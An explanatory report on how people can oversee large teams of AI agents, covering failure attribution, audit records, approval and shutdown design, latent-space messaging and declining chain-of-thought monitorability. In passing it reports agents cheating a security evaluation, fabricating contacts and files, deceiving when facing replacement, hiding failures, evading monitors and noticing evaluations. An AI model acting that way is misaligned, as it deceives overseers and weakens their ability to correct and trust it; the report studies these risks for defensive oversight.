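Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they think it means. For Fermat's Last Theorem this is easy, because the statement fits on one line. Anthropic's team also derived the version of the statement already in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Some definitions in the middle of the proof are narrower than usual, but they cannot weaken the final result, because it matches Mathlib's statement.

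The classification needs more human attention. Under the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, so a reader has to trust the definitions of all of them. If the definition of one family accidentally admitted every group, Lean would accept a trivial proof of a worthless theorem. The Tsinghua team faced a related problem when it translated papers by different authors into Lean, because two of its sources defined a term in conflicting ways. Its system stops at anything doubtful and passes the question to a person.

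People also have to check the proof checker itself. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean to produce a short, false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean appeared to accept. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that, for an extremely large position in a text, Lean's definition of a text operation and the operation's compiled code gave different results, one empty and the other not. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, including Fermat's theorem.

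The bug was outside the kernel. The false proof passed only because it relied on Lean's compiler, which adds an extra axiom. A single command that lists a proof's axioms would have shown it. Anthropic's build would have rejected the proof because of that axiom, but a reader who looked only at the check marks on the screen would have been fooled. Lean's developers fixed the underlying problem within five days.

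A verified proof may also leave people understanding little more than before. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was right, and writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing about the mathematics from the new version. The proof files were also hard to read. Anthropic removed the agents' notes before publication because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, and about two in five of the theorem statements in the files repeated one in another file. According to the project's documentation, its versions of several famous theorems should not be cited as the general results, because the agents proved only the special cases they needed.

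This matters when people want to build on the work. A mathematician has to know why a proof works to extend it, and a maintainer has to repair it. When Anthropic's team moved the project to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of its proof files needed individual repairs.

### A correct proof and the agents' conduct

Lean's kernel checks only the submitted proof. An agent could look for a way out of its isolated computer, delete another agent's notes or take far more than its share of computing power, and still submit a valid proof. The OpenAI agents that cooperated to cheat on a security evaluation in July 2026 showed that large groups can do much that their task did not require.

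In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic admits that incidents it reported on July 30 showed it was relying largely on a single layer of defense, the setup of the test environment. It concluded that it also needed explicit limits in the agents' instructions, procedures to confirm that an environment is sealed, and monitoring that can step in immediately.

The company used several layers of safeguards in November, when 1,000 agents reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. Martin and colleagues report that each agent worked in an isolated virtual machine with no internet access, whose only outside connection was a gateway to the Claude model, the shared code and the shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. None of these measures was needed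 to establish that the proof was correct.

Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical argument, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier project. It appointed one agent as lead and 999 as helpers, but otherwise let them decide how to organize the work.

The excerpts from August contain some signs of good conduct. About 25 minutes after the platform marked the theorem as proved, a member of the team asked excitedly whether the whole thing was formalized. An agent replied that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". But Claude itself chose most of the published excerpts, so they cannot show how the agents usually behaved.

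People cannot read everything either. The November team wrote about two billion tokens, a third as many as the August team. At 300 tokens a minute, one person would need more than twelve years to read the November team's output without a break.

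## What a human can learn from records and reports

Even someone who spent twelve years reading the November team's output might not be able to explain how the agents arrived at the proof. Each message could be clear by itself while the reasons for a decision were scattered across several agents' records. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for an Australian government department, calls this "oversight illegibility" and attributes it to agents planning and discussing their work in many separate contexts. It distinguishes this from "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can check.

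The twenty-company search has only six transcripts, and an analyst could follow each one. But the purchase of company 15 is in the second subagent's transcript, and company 15's own figure is in the fourth's. Neither transcript contains a mistake, and more detail in either would not help, because only someone who connects the two will notice the double counting.

Reid and colleagues suggest a direct test of whether people understand a whole run. An organization gives reviewers a finished run and asks them to reconstruct what happened and why, what evidence the agents used, and where someone could have intervened. It then measures how accurate the reconstructions are, how long they take, and which handoffs the reviewers missed.

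### The time it takes to read

Moonshot's K2.6 can make more than 4,000 tool calls on one task. A person who spent 30 seconds reading each call would need 33 hours, or more than four working days, to read 4,000 of them.

A reviewer could instead read a random 5% of the steps, which takes 100 minutes. If the outcome depended on a single step, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If the reviewer needs to see both of two particular steps, as with companies 7 and 15, the chance is about 0.25%. As with long arguments, random checks are much better at catching faults that recur.

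Working backward from the result is often quicker. To check company 7's figure, an analyst can go from the table to the second subagent's report and then to the filing. Checking all twenty companies this way takes half an hour. But the analyst could find all twenty figures correct and still miss the double counting, because each check follows one branch of the tree and finding the error requires comparing two.

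### How a caveat disappears

Suppose company 7's filing lists research spending of $840 million, up from $700 million, with a note that $90 million of this came from company 15, which company 7 bought in June. The second subagent reports "$840 million, up from $700 million, including an acquisition". The coordinator's table has columns only for the two years and the change, so the coordinator enters 840, 700 and 20% and leaves out the acquisition. The final report ranks company 7 first for growth, although its spending rose by only about 7% without the acquisition.

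The client draws a false conclusion from an accurate figure, even though no agent lied. The subagent left out the name of the acquired company because nothing in its instructions suggested that the name mattered. The coordinator left out the acquisition because the table had no place for it.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run in which agents lost a correct fact before reaching the final answer. The task was to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead. The answer at step 19 was five films, when it should have been six, and someone who read only the last few steps would have had no reason to doubt it.

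Reid and colleagues recommend "structured handoffs", in which agents fill in a form instead of writing free text. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate written request, but the booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. On a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would have been empty, and the booking agent would have asked for the missing details.

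A field for acquisitions would have preserved the caveat about company 7 in the same way. But a form has room only for what its designer anticipated, and the coordinator's three-column table was already a form. Agents also need somewhere to note anything else that might change how a reader interprets the figures.

Information can also gain credibility as it passes between agents. Reid and colleagues recount an incident from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file and named it as if it were an export of the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them that the list did not exist. A label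 showing the file's creator and source would have made the mistake easier to spot.

### Delegating to someone who knows more

Economists have long studied how people oversee work they cannot fully observe. They call this the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, meaning anyone who acts on another's behalf. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that AI systems with a coordinator have the same structure. The person who set the task is the coordinator's principal, and the coordinator is its subagents' principal, so information can go missing at both levels.

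Rauba and colleagues begin their argument with private information. A subagent has read filings that the coordinator has not, and its reasoning may never reach the coordinator. The principal could inspect everything, but checking that a subagent missed nothing in four filings means reading all four, which is the work the subagent was given. The agent's aims may also differ from the principal's. They cite experiments in which models deceived people or pursued goals that nobody had given them, for instance when the models learned that they were about to be replaced. The resulting gap between what the principal wanted and what the system does is called agency loss.

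When an employer cannot see how hard an employee works, one standard remedy is to pay a bonus for good results. In one example, hard work at a gold mine raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and otherwise the mine yields $500. On a fixed wage, the employee has no reason to work hard, and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for a large find makes the effort worthwhile for the employee and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433 after the bonus.

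The bonus works because the owner can see the gold. Developers who reward agents for good results also rely on being able to see whether the results are good. They may not be able to tell with a research table, because the double counting doesn't show in the finished version.

Rauba and colleagues consider private information harmless as long as agents report truthfully and share the principal's aims. The lost caveat is a counterexample, because the second subagent was truthful and had no competing aim but did not know which facts the coordinator needed. Asking it a better question might have fixed that, but improving its incentives would not have.

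AI agents are much easier to oversee than employees in one respect. The software around them can record every tool call, and an overseer can search the record. The overseer can also rerun the work from just before a decision with one input changed, which an employer can't do with an employee's work.

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a tool for comparing several runs of the same task, described in *InconLens*. It lines the runs up at shared milestones, such as working out how a database is organized, even if the agents reached them in different ways. A developer can see where successful and failed runs diverged and open the original logs at that point. Yan and colleagues supported the tool with a case study and expert interviews but did not measure how much it helps. In the twenty-company search, a second run might give companies 7 and 15 to the same subagent and produce a total $90 million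 lower than the first, which would lead the analyst to the problem.

Rerunning a job does not always help, however. If every run divides the companies the same way, every run may count the money twice. Fully checking a job with 4,000 tool calls by repeating it takes less of a person's time, but uses about as much computing power as the first run. Web pages may also change between runs, and a rerun cannot undo an email that was already sent.

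Records therefore deal quite well with the argument's concern about hidden actions, because the surrounding software logs what an agent did regardless of what the agent reports. They help less with private information, because an analyst who can search six transcripts for the word "acquisition" in a second still has to think of searching for it.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent, at which step, caused a run to fail. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of that step. A step is a decisive error if replacing the agent's action with a correct one and rerunning everything after it makes the task succeed. The earliest decisive error is the root cause.

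This definition is hard to apply when results vary by chance. If a system succeeds at a task half the time, rerunning it from an early step without correcting anything will turn a failure into a success about half the time. Almost any early step could therefore look decisive after a single rerun.

Much of the later research builds on two works from 2025. Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of design, coordination and verification failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The paper's best methods found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

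Newer methods do much better on the same logs. Deng and colleagues' system maps which earlier steps each step took information from, then follows each suspicious step forward to see whether its error spread or a later step corrected it. It found the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backward from the final result, following handoffs and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur between steps. It gives a language model those connected steps in detail and a brief outline of the rest. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple statistical program to rank steps by the words and word fragments they contain, and finds the step without a language model. The table shows how often each method picked exactly the right step.

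| Method | Failed runs | Average steps per run | Right step found |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, automatically generated teams | 9 | 54.8% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built teams | 52 | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, a set of long runs | 156 | 23.6% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, planted errors | 6 | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, natural failures | 27 | 27.1% |

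Luo and colleagues' method did worse on the sets with longer runs, where people most need help. Even so, a wrong guess can be useful if it is close. On the 156-step runs, the guess was within five steps of the labeled error 36% of the time. Reading the guessed step and the five on either side takes less than six minutes, compared with 78 minutes for the whole run. Eleven steps chosen at random would include the error only about 7% of the time.

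The high score on planted errors is weak evidence of how well the program finds real ones. Natural failures are harder partly because the runs are longer and there are fewer of them to train on. But when Duan and colleagues hid the content words in the planted-error logs, their program still found the right step 86.8% of the time. It hardly relied on what a step was about, which suggests that planting an error leaves recognizable traces in the wording. On agent systems absent from its training data, the program was right 49.0% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that always picks the last step (49.4%). *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns of this problem, that a method can score well by learning where in a run the labeled step tends to be.

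Shortlists of possible decisive steps are more promising. On another set of natural failures, with about nine steps per run, Duan and colleagues' top three choices included the decisive step 78% of the time, compared with 35% for random choices. A developer could then make the final judgment.

People often disagree about that judgment. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, three experienced developers labeled failed runs. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports much less agreement when annotators could mark several steps. Of the steps that anyone marked as causing a failure, only 16.2% were marked by all three annotators, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

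Some of this disagreement arises because a failure can be preventable at more than one step. The coordinator could have prevented the double counting by asking about acquisitions in its instructions, or later by following up the word "acquisition". The second subagent could have prevented it by naming company 15. Under Jin and colleagues' definition, the instructions are to blame because they came first, but a developer might reasonably prefer to fix the report format. Reid and colleagues also describe "diffuse causation", in which harm arises from many individually reasonable actions and no step is decisive.

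A diagnosis can be useful even when other diagnoses are possible. When Deng and colleagues gave their system's diagnoses to a program that rewrites agents' instructions after failures, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual feedback.

In all these tests, somebody already knows that the run failed. An overseer often has to discover the failure first, and the table of twenty companies would look normal.

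### What developers look for in a record

In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers about how they diagnose failures. All eight found it mentally demanding to get an overview from the logs. Some took notes and rebuilt the system's plan by hand. One pointed out that judging an agent's action in isolation can mislead, because a later action may make up for one that failed.

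Sheng and colleagues then built a tool that describes a run at three levels. The top level covers the overall plan and how it went, the middle covers the actions taken for each part, and the bottom contains the original logs. Twelve developers used both this tool and a reduced version with only the logs to diagnose a faulty system. They found more errors with the layered version and said it was less mentally demanding. The test was small, and the developers knew there were faults to find, but it is direct evidence that organizing a record can help people understand it.

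What a record should include also depends on who will read it. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people at a large technology company who both built and used multi-agent systems. Some said that developers need to see everything, including what each agent knew when it made a decision, but that ordinary users are better served by a short account of what the system did and what it cannot do. People who worked under strict regulation wanted to trace how the system had used data. A summary short enough not to overwhelm ordinary users would leave out what an auditor needs.

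Several interviewees saw logs mainly as something to consult after a failure. One said, "usually people don't care until it is relevant for them". The catch-22 in the title is that buyers first want proof that a system works and ask about transparency only once they depend on it. By then it may be too late to record what an investigator needs. In the twenty-company search, a developer who had saved only the subagents' final reports could not find out whether the acquired company's name had ever appeared in the second subagent's context.

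### Agents' accounts of their own work

Asking the agents what happened takes much less time than reading their logs, but the answers may not match what they did. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 800 agents in pairs. Each agent chose how much risk to take in a foraging game, and the pair's result depended on the average of the two choices. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. The researchers compared the agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

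People who gave more weight to their partner's interests when choosing also claimed less undue credit. This link was weaker among the agents, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues conclude that overseers should not rely on agents' self-reports alone. The evidence is narrow because every agent ran on Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, and gave its account as a number on a five-point scale. An agent asked to explain a specific tool call might give a more reliable account.

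*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on more serious mismatches, in which agents hid failures from the people they worked for by reporting unsupported results, quietly substituting one source for another or making up files. An overseer can catch much of this by comparing an agent's report with the surrounding software's record of its tool calls. If the fourth subagent claims to have read company 15's annual report, the log will show whether it opened the file. The next section discusses whether a subagent's written reasoning is any more trustworthy than its report.

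### Letting AI read the transcripts

A language model can read 4,000 steps in minutes, group similar events and answer questions about them. Reid and colleagues recommend such tools for human reviewers, along with a diagram of which agents passed information to which. A model that reads all six transcripts of the twenty-company search has a real chance of detecting that company 15 appears in two of them, which no subagent could do.

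Using a model to summarize the records adds another agent and another handoff to the chain. If the summarizer runs on the same model as the coordinator, it may omit the same details. People also tend to trust fluent writing. Mitchell and colleagues warn that systems trained on users' approval may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, because tired reviewers approve them quickly.

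Suppose a 40-line summary covers 4,000 steps, and each line links to the steps behind it. A reviewer can check ten lines against three steps each in 15 minutes. That is a good way to find false statements, but it cannot reveal omissions, because an omitted fact has no line to check. To look for omissions, the reviewer has to pick steps from the log and check whether the summary accounts for them. The developers in Yan and colleagues' study also wanted the original logs within reach, even when they liked the summaries.

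Reviewers can also ask narrower questions than "what happened?" For the company table, it would be useful to ask for the warnings, including the word "acquisition", that appear in the subagents' reports but not in the final report.

Confidence scores make a summary look more precise than it is. In *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, Custers and Aslansefat (2026) calculated how confident small models were at each stage of an insurance analysis. In one example, most stages scored around 80% but the whole workflow scored 55%, so a report that listed only the stage scores would have been too reassuring. The combined score also did not show how well the agents caught mistakes. The workflow had the highest average confidence, 73%, with Llama 2, but the agents detected only 45% of the faults the researchers had introduced into the data. With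 Qwen2.5, average confidence was 60% and the agents detected 90% of the faults.

### What a person can still approve or stop

Many systems require a person to approve actions as they go. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users who see one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They also argue that these users gradually lose the skill to judge the underlying work, because they do less of it themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when the operator has to step in.

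Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results, but have to authorize an agent's actions as its plan unfolds. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but note that a tired reviewer may not read them. The third is that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on the approval of inattentive people could make matters worse.

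Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from people working with a single AI assistant, so it does not show how quickly someone overseeing a team of agents would lose skill or attention. But it makes a strong case against asking for approval at every step. Reid and colleagues propose leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules. Humans would review only actions that are irreversible, unusual, far-reaching or visible outside the organization, or for which the system's confidence is low.

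In the twenty-company search, the analyst could usefully make these decisions:

- Before the work starts, settle what counts as research spending and how to treat acquisitions.
- During the run, decide whether the system may exceed its budget or use confidential data.
- At the end, decide whether to send the table to the client.

Three ten-minute decisions take half an hour. Approving every web search would take far longer and would not reveal the double counting, because every search was reasonable. The first decision is especially valuable because it depends on what the client wants to know, which the analyst understands better than the agents do. It is also valuable because one sentence about acquisitions would reach all five subagents.

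The way a system asks for approval also matters. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and that agents present related actions together. Organizations can plant known errors to check whether reviewers still notice them, and can assign approvals to someone who does not benefit from granting them. Reid and colleagues would also cap the number of reviews per person. Above that limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

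One agent can end up using approval that was given only to another. Suppose the analyst lets the coordinator send email but not the subagents. A subagent can ask the coordinator to send a message on its behalf, and the coordinator may treat the request as authorized. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking permission at each sensitive action instead of only once at the start.

Stopping a system requires less understanding than approving its work. A person who sees agents opening files that have nothing to do with the task can halt them first and investigate afterward. But the stop has to reach every agent. If someone shuts down only the coordinator, its subagents may keep running with nothing coordinating them. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down the whole tree of agents, and that each subagent also have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails.

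Subagents can do a lot before a person decides to stop them. If 100 subagents each take a step every ten seconds, they take 3,000 steps while a person spends five minutes deciding. Most of those steps will be harmless searches and drafts. The system can hold the few actions that would be hard to undo, such as sending a message, making a payment or deleting a file, in a queue until a person approves them, so that even a slow decision to stop can prevent them.

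## Whether reasoning and messages stay readable

A log of tool calls shows what agents did, while their reasons are mostly in the chain of thought before each action and in the messages they exchanged. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (July 2025) described reasoning in human language as a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warned that the opportunity may be fragile. Evidence from late 2026 supports the warning for single agents. Much less is known about the messages within a team.

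### Monitorability, faithfulness and complete records

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Faithfulness is narrower and means that a chain of thought reflects the reasoning that actually produced the model's behavior. A record is complete if it contains everything the agents wrote and did.

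A record can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the fourth subagent in the twenty-company search remembers company 15's research spending from its training data, writes the figure in its draft, and only then opens the filing, which its report names as the source. The record is complete but the explanation is unfaithful. An analyst can still catch the problem because the log shows that the subagent wrote the figure before opening the filing. If a subagent instead writes down its real reasons in abbreviations that only copies of the same model understand, the record is complete and faithful, but the analyst can't use it.

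*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that readable and faithful reasoning helps only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behavior. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) traces a chain from a model's internal computation to its written reasoning, then to the monitor. For agents, the chain also includes their actions. Each link can fail separately, so each needs its own test.

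Researchers measure monitorability in different ways. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI study, multiplies the share of bad runs that a monitor flags by the share of good runs that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad runs and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rates the written reasoning on whether a person can follow it and whether it includes every step the model needed for its answer. These ratings give a lower bound on monitorability, since an AI monitor may understand text that a person cannot.

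### Why a team might be easier to monitor

A single model can work out part of a plan internally without writing it down, but subagents with separate contexts have to send messages to share a plan. If the second subagent reads about the purchase of company 15 and the fourth needs to know, the second has to put that fact in a message, and the software can store every message. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) contrasts such messages with those of older trained agents, which sent each other numbers. A human supervisor can read messages in ordinary language without decoding them.

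This hope rests on the assumptions that agents have to exchange information to cooperate, that they exchange it as text, that the text means what it seems to mean, and that someone reads it.

### Cooperation without much communication

Agents have to communicate when one holds a fact that the others need. They have much less need to discuss choices that copies of one model would all make anyway. The sellers in Anthropic's simulated market matched prices without any private channel.

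In the twenty-company search, all five subagents might independently decide to count an acquired company's spending as growth. The table would then follow a consistent policy that nobody had chosen, and no message would mention it. Reading the messages helps an overseer trace how facts pass between agents, but finding a shared habit like this one requires comparing what the agents did.

### Messages made of numbers

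Agents could also stop using text. When a language model processes text, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at each of its layers. To generate the next token, it compares a third list, the query, with all the stored keys and gives the most weight to the values whose keys match best. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache and serve as the model's memory of its context.

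Normally a subagent turns its findings into text, and the coordinator reads the text and builds a new cache from it. LatentMAS, a method from 2025, skips both steps. As *KVMARK* (2026) explains, the sender passes on its entire cache,

M = {K⁽ˡ⁾, V⁽ˡ⁾}, for l = 1, …, L

where L is the number of layers and K⁽ˡ⁾ and V⁽ˡ⁾ are the keys and values at layer l. The receiver continues as if it had done the sender's reading and thinking itself. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how the software can join the sender's cache to the cache of the receiver's own instructions, layer by layer, and renumber the positions so that the two form one sequence. This is simplest when both agents are the same model, which is how many developers build subagents.

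Cache-to-Cache, also from 2025, connects different models. One model can't directly use another's numbers, so developers have to train an adapter to translate them. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports that these adapters are large and that both models must have the same text in context. Its method sends a compressed summary of whatever the receiving model lacks. In early experiments with a shared context, its 13-megabyte adapter could be more accurate than a 956-megabyte Cache-to-Cache adapter. When the contexts differed, as they usually do in a team, the new method was 8.5 times as fast as exchanging text and also improved accuracy.

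Other results are similar. Zhang writes that LatentMAS reportedly improved on text by 14.6% without any training. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that, in one of its two settings, a later method outperformed both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair.

*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) offers the explanation that a model loses information when it converts its internal state into words. In the example of company 7, the second subagent's cache would have carried the acquired company's name to the coordinator, because the filing was in that subagent's context, though the coordinator might still have ignored it. Sharing caches could therefore reduce the losses that make text handoffs unreliable, while removing the text that lets people notice those losses.

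The loss of readability is severe. If a model has 36 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token at each layer, handing over a 40,000-token context means sending about 2.9 billion numbers. A company could save a complete record of them, but nobody could read it. Tampering is also harder to notice. *KVMARK* addresses this with a watermark intended to reveal changes to a cache in transit.

A trained decoder might recover some of the meaning of agents' internal messages. *Draft-KV* (2026) trains these messages so that a model can reconstruct text from them before agents use them for a task. It also examines whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which message arrives. If an unrelated message helped just as much, the gain would have little to do with communication. But the reconstructed text an overseer reads could leave out what the receiver relied on.

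*Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (August 2026) and *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (October 2026) both describe deployed multi-agent systems as still communicating only in natural language. Text works between any two models, and customers who rent a model over the internet usually have no access to its cache. A laboratory that runs thousands of copies of its own model has access to the cache and doesn't need to connect different models. It also has the most to gain in speed.

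### How messages could become shorthand

Even if agents keep to text, training can change what the text means. Rewarding results doesn't encourage agents to write clearly for people, and a penalty on token use pushes them to write less. Suppose a team scores 1 for a correct table and loses 0.001 for each token in its messages. With clear messages totaling 200 tokens, it succeeds 90% of the time and scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average. With a code that takes only 20 tokens, it succeeds 88% of the time and averages 0.88 − 0.02 = 0.86. Training would favor the code even though it makes the team slightly less accurate.

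Training only the coordinator should limit this drift, because its instructions still have to make sense to frozen subagents that learned from ordinary language. When the coordinator and subagents learn together, they can adjust to each other. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela that predates the current generation of language models. Agents first learned human language, then trained on a reward that ignored language. Their messages remained useful to them but drifted substantially from ordinary usage, unless the researchers added constraints on grammar and meaning.

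Researchers do not appear to have published a test of whether people can still read the messages of large language models that have been trained together on results. In Zhang's survey, rewards for what individual messages contribute are the rarest kind of credit. One of the few such methods rewards messages that help resolve a debate, partly to stop agents from padding them, so a badly chosen reward can also make messages longer.

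Researchers have observed agents' language drifting without training. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents treat a fictional alien. One agent could see the symptoms and act, while the other had the list of treatments. Each character in a message used up a second of the patient's time. They ran GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 15 rounds per run, with a limit of either 150 or 2,000 characters. In half the runs, the agents could also talk freely between rounds about how to do better.

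The agents continued in English with the large budget, but developed compact codes when they had the small budget and the discussions. The researchers describe these codes as "incomprehensible to humans". The codes had a kind of grammar, so the agents could form and understand combinations they had never used before. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured the change with perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each token is, on average, as hard as choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Average perplexity under GPT-2, an old model of English, rose from 320 to 1,700. This shows that the messages became much less like English, but not that people couldn't read them, because a terse note that a doctor could read would also score high.

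The agents' weights never changed, so ordinary use under a tight limit was enough for them to invent codes. Two weaker open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, did not invent codes. But weaker models could learn an existing code by watching earlier rounds, without access to the discussions in which the agents had agreed on it, so an AI monitor might be able to learn it too. A person with a record of the discussions could look up many of the conventions, but someone who saw only the later messages would find them much harder to understand.

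Related work gives some reason to be cautious about translation. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models prompted to invent efficient ways of describing images could produce ones that outsiders struggled to interpret. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) reported that programs that translate agents' invented languages into human language sometimes make up details.

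Developers might lower the reward whenever a monitor finds something objectionable in an agent's reasoning or messages. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and inventing figures earns 1 because the grader cannot tell. A penalty of 1 for admitting the invention reduces that reward to zero, but an agent that invents figures without mentioning it still earns 1. The penalty can therefore teach agents to stop admitting that they invent figures while they continue to do it. Reid and colleagues warn that monitoring may itself push teams of agents toward hidden messages, though their framework does not measure how often this happens.

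### What monitors can still see

When teams of agents write billions of tokens, mostly other models will read their messages. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning. A monitor with a one-million-token context window would have to fill it about 2,000 times to read everything that Anthropic's November team wrote while reproducing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The developers would therefore have to divide the monitoring too, with the same risk of losing facts in handoffs.

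UK AISI tests how much a monitor can learn from a single agent. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a broader set of tasks and reaches a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

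Models also have limited control over what their reasoning contains. When UK AISI told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, recent models did better than earlier ones but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when told, and UK AISI gives no figures for how often they leave content out in ordinary use. Recent models also succeeded more often than earlier ones at getting past a monitor that saw only their actions.

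Test results may also differ from ordinary behavior because models can consider whether they are being evaluated, as Claude Mythos 5.2 did in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. UK AISI still regards monitoring as useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

Developers report similar changes. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. According to The Stack, GPT-6 Astra's published documentation included a UK AISI review that also found the model more opaque than the previous one.

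### What drives the decline

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, measures how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write when they reason. Models with lower perplexity after their first stage of training, meaning they predict ordinary text better, reason better without writing anything down. Some changes in model design also improve this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the written reasoning.

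Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, because a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning out. OpenAI nevertheless expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The link to pretraining matters most for that forecast, since developers are trying to lower perplexity at that stage. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link and asks the leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models.

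OpenAI's earlier results were more encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* found no material harm from reinforcement learning at the scale it tested. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that more training after pretraining made them worse at it. The November study found that such training can have the opposite effect, so developers cannot assume a good result for one model will hold for the next.

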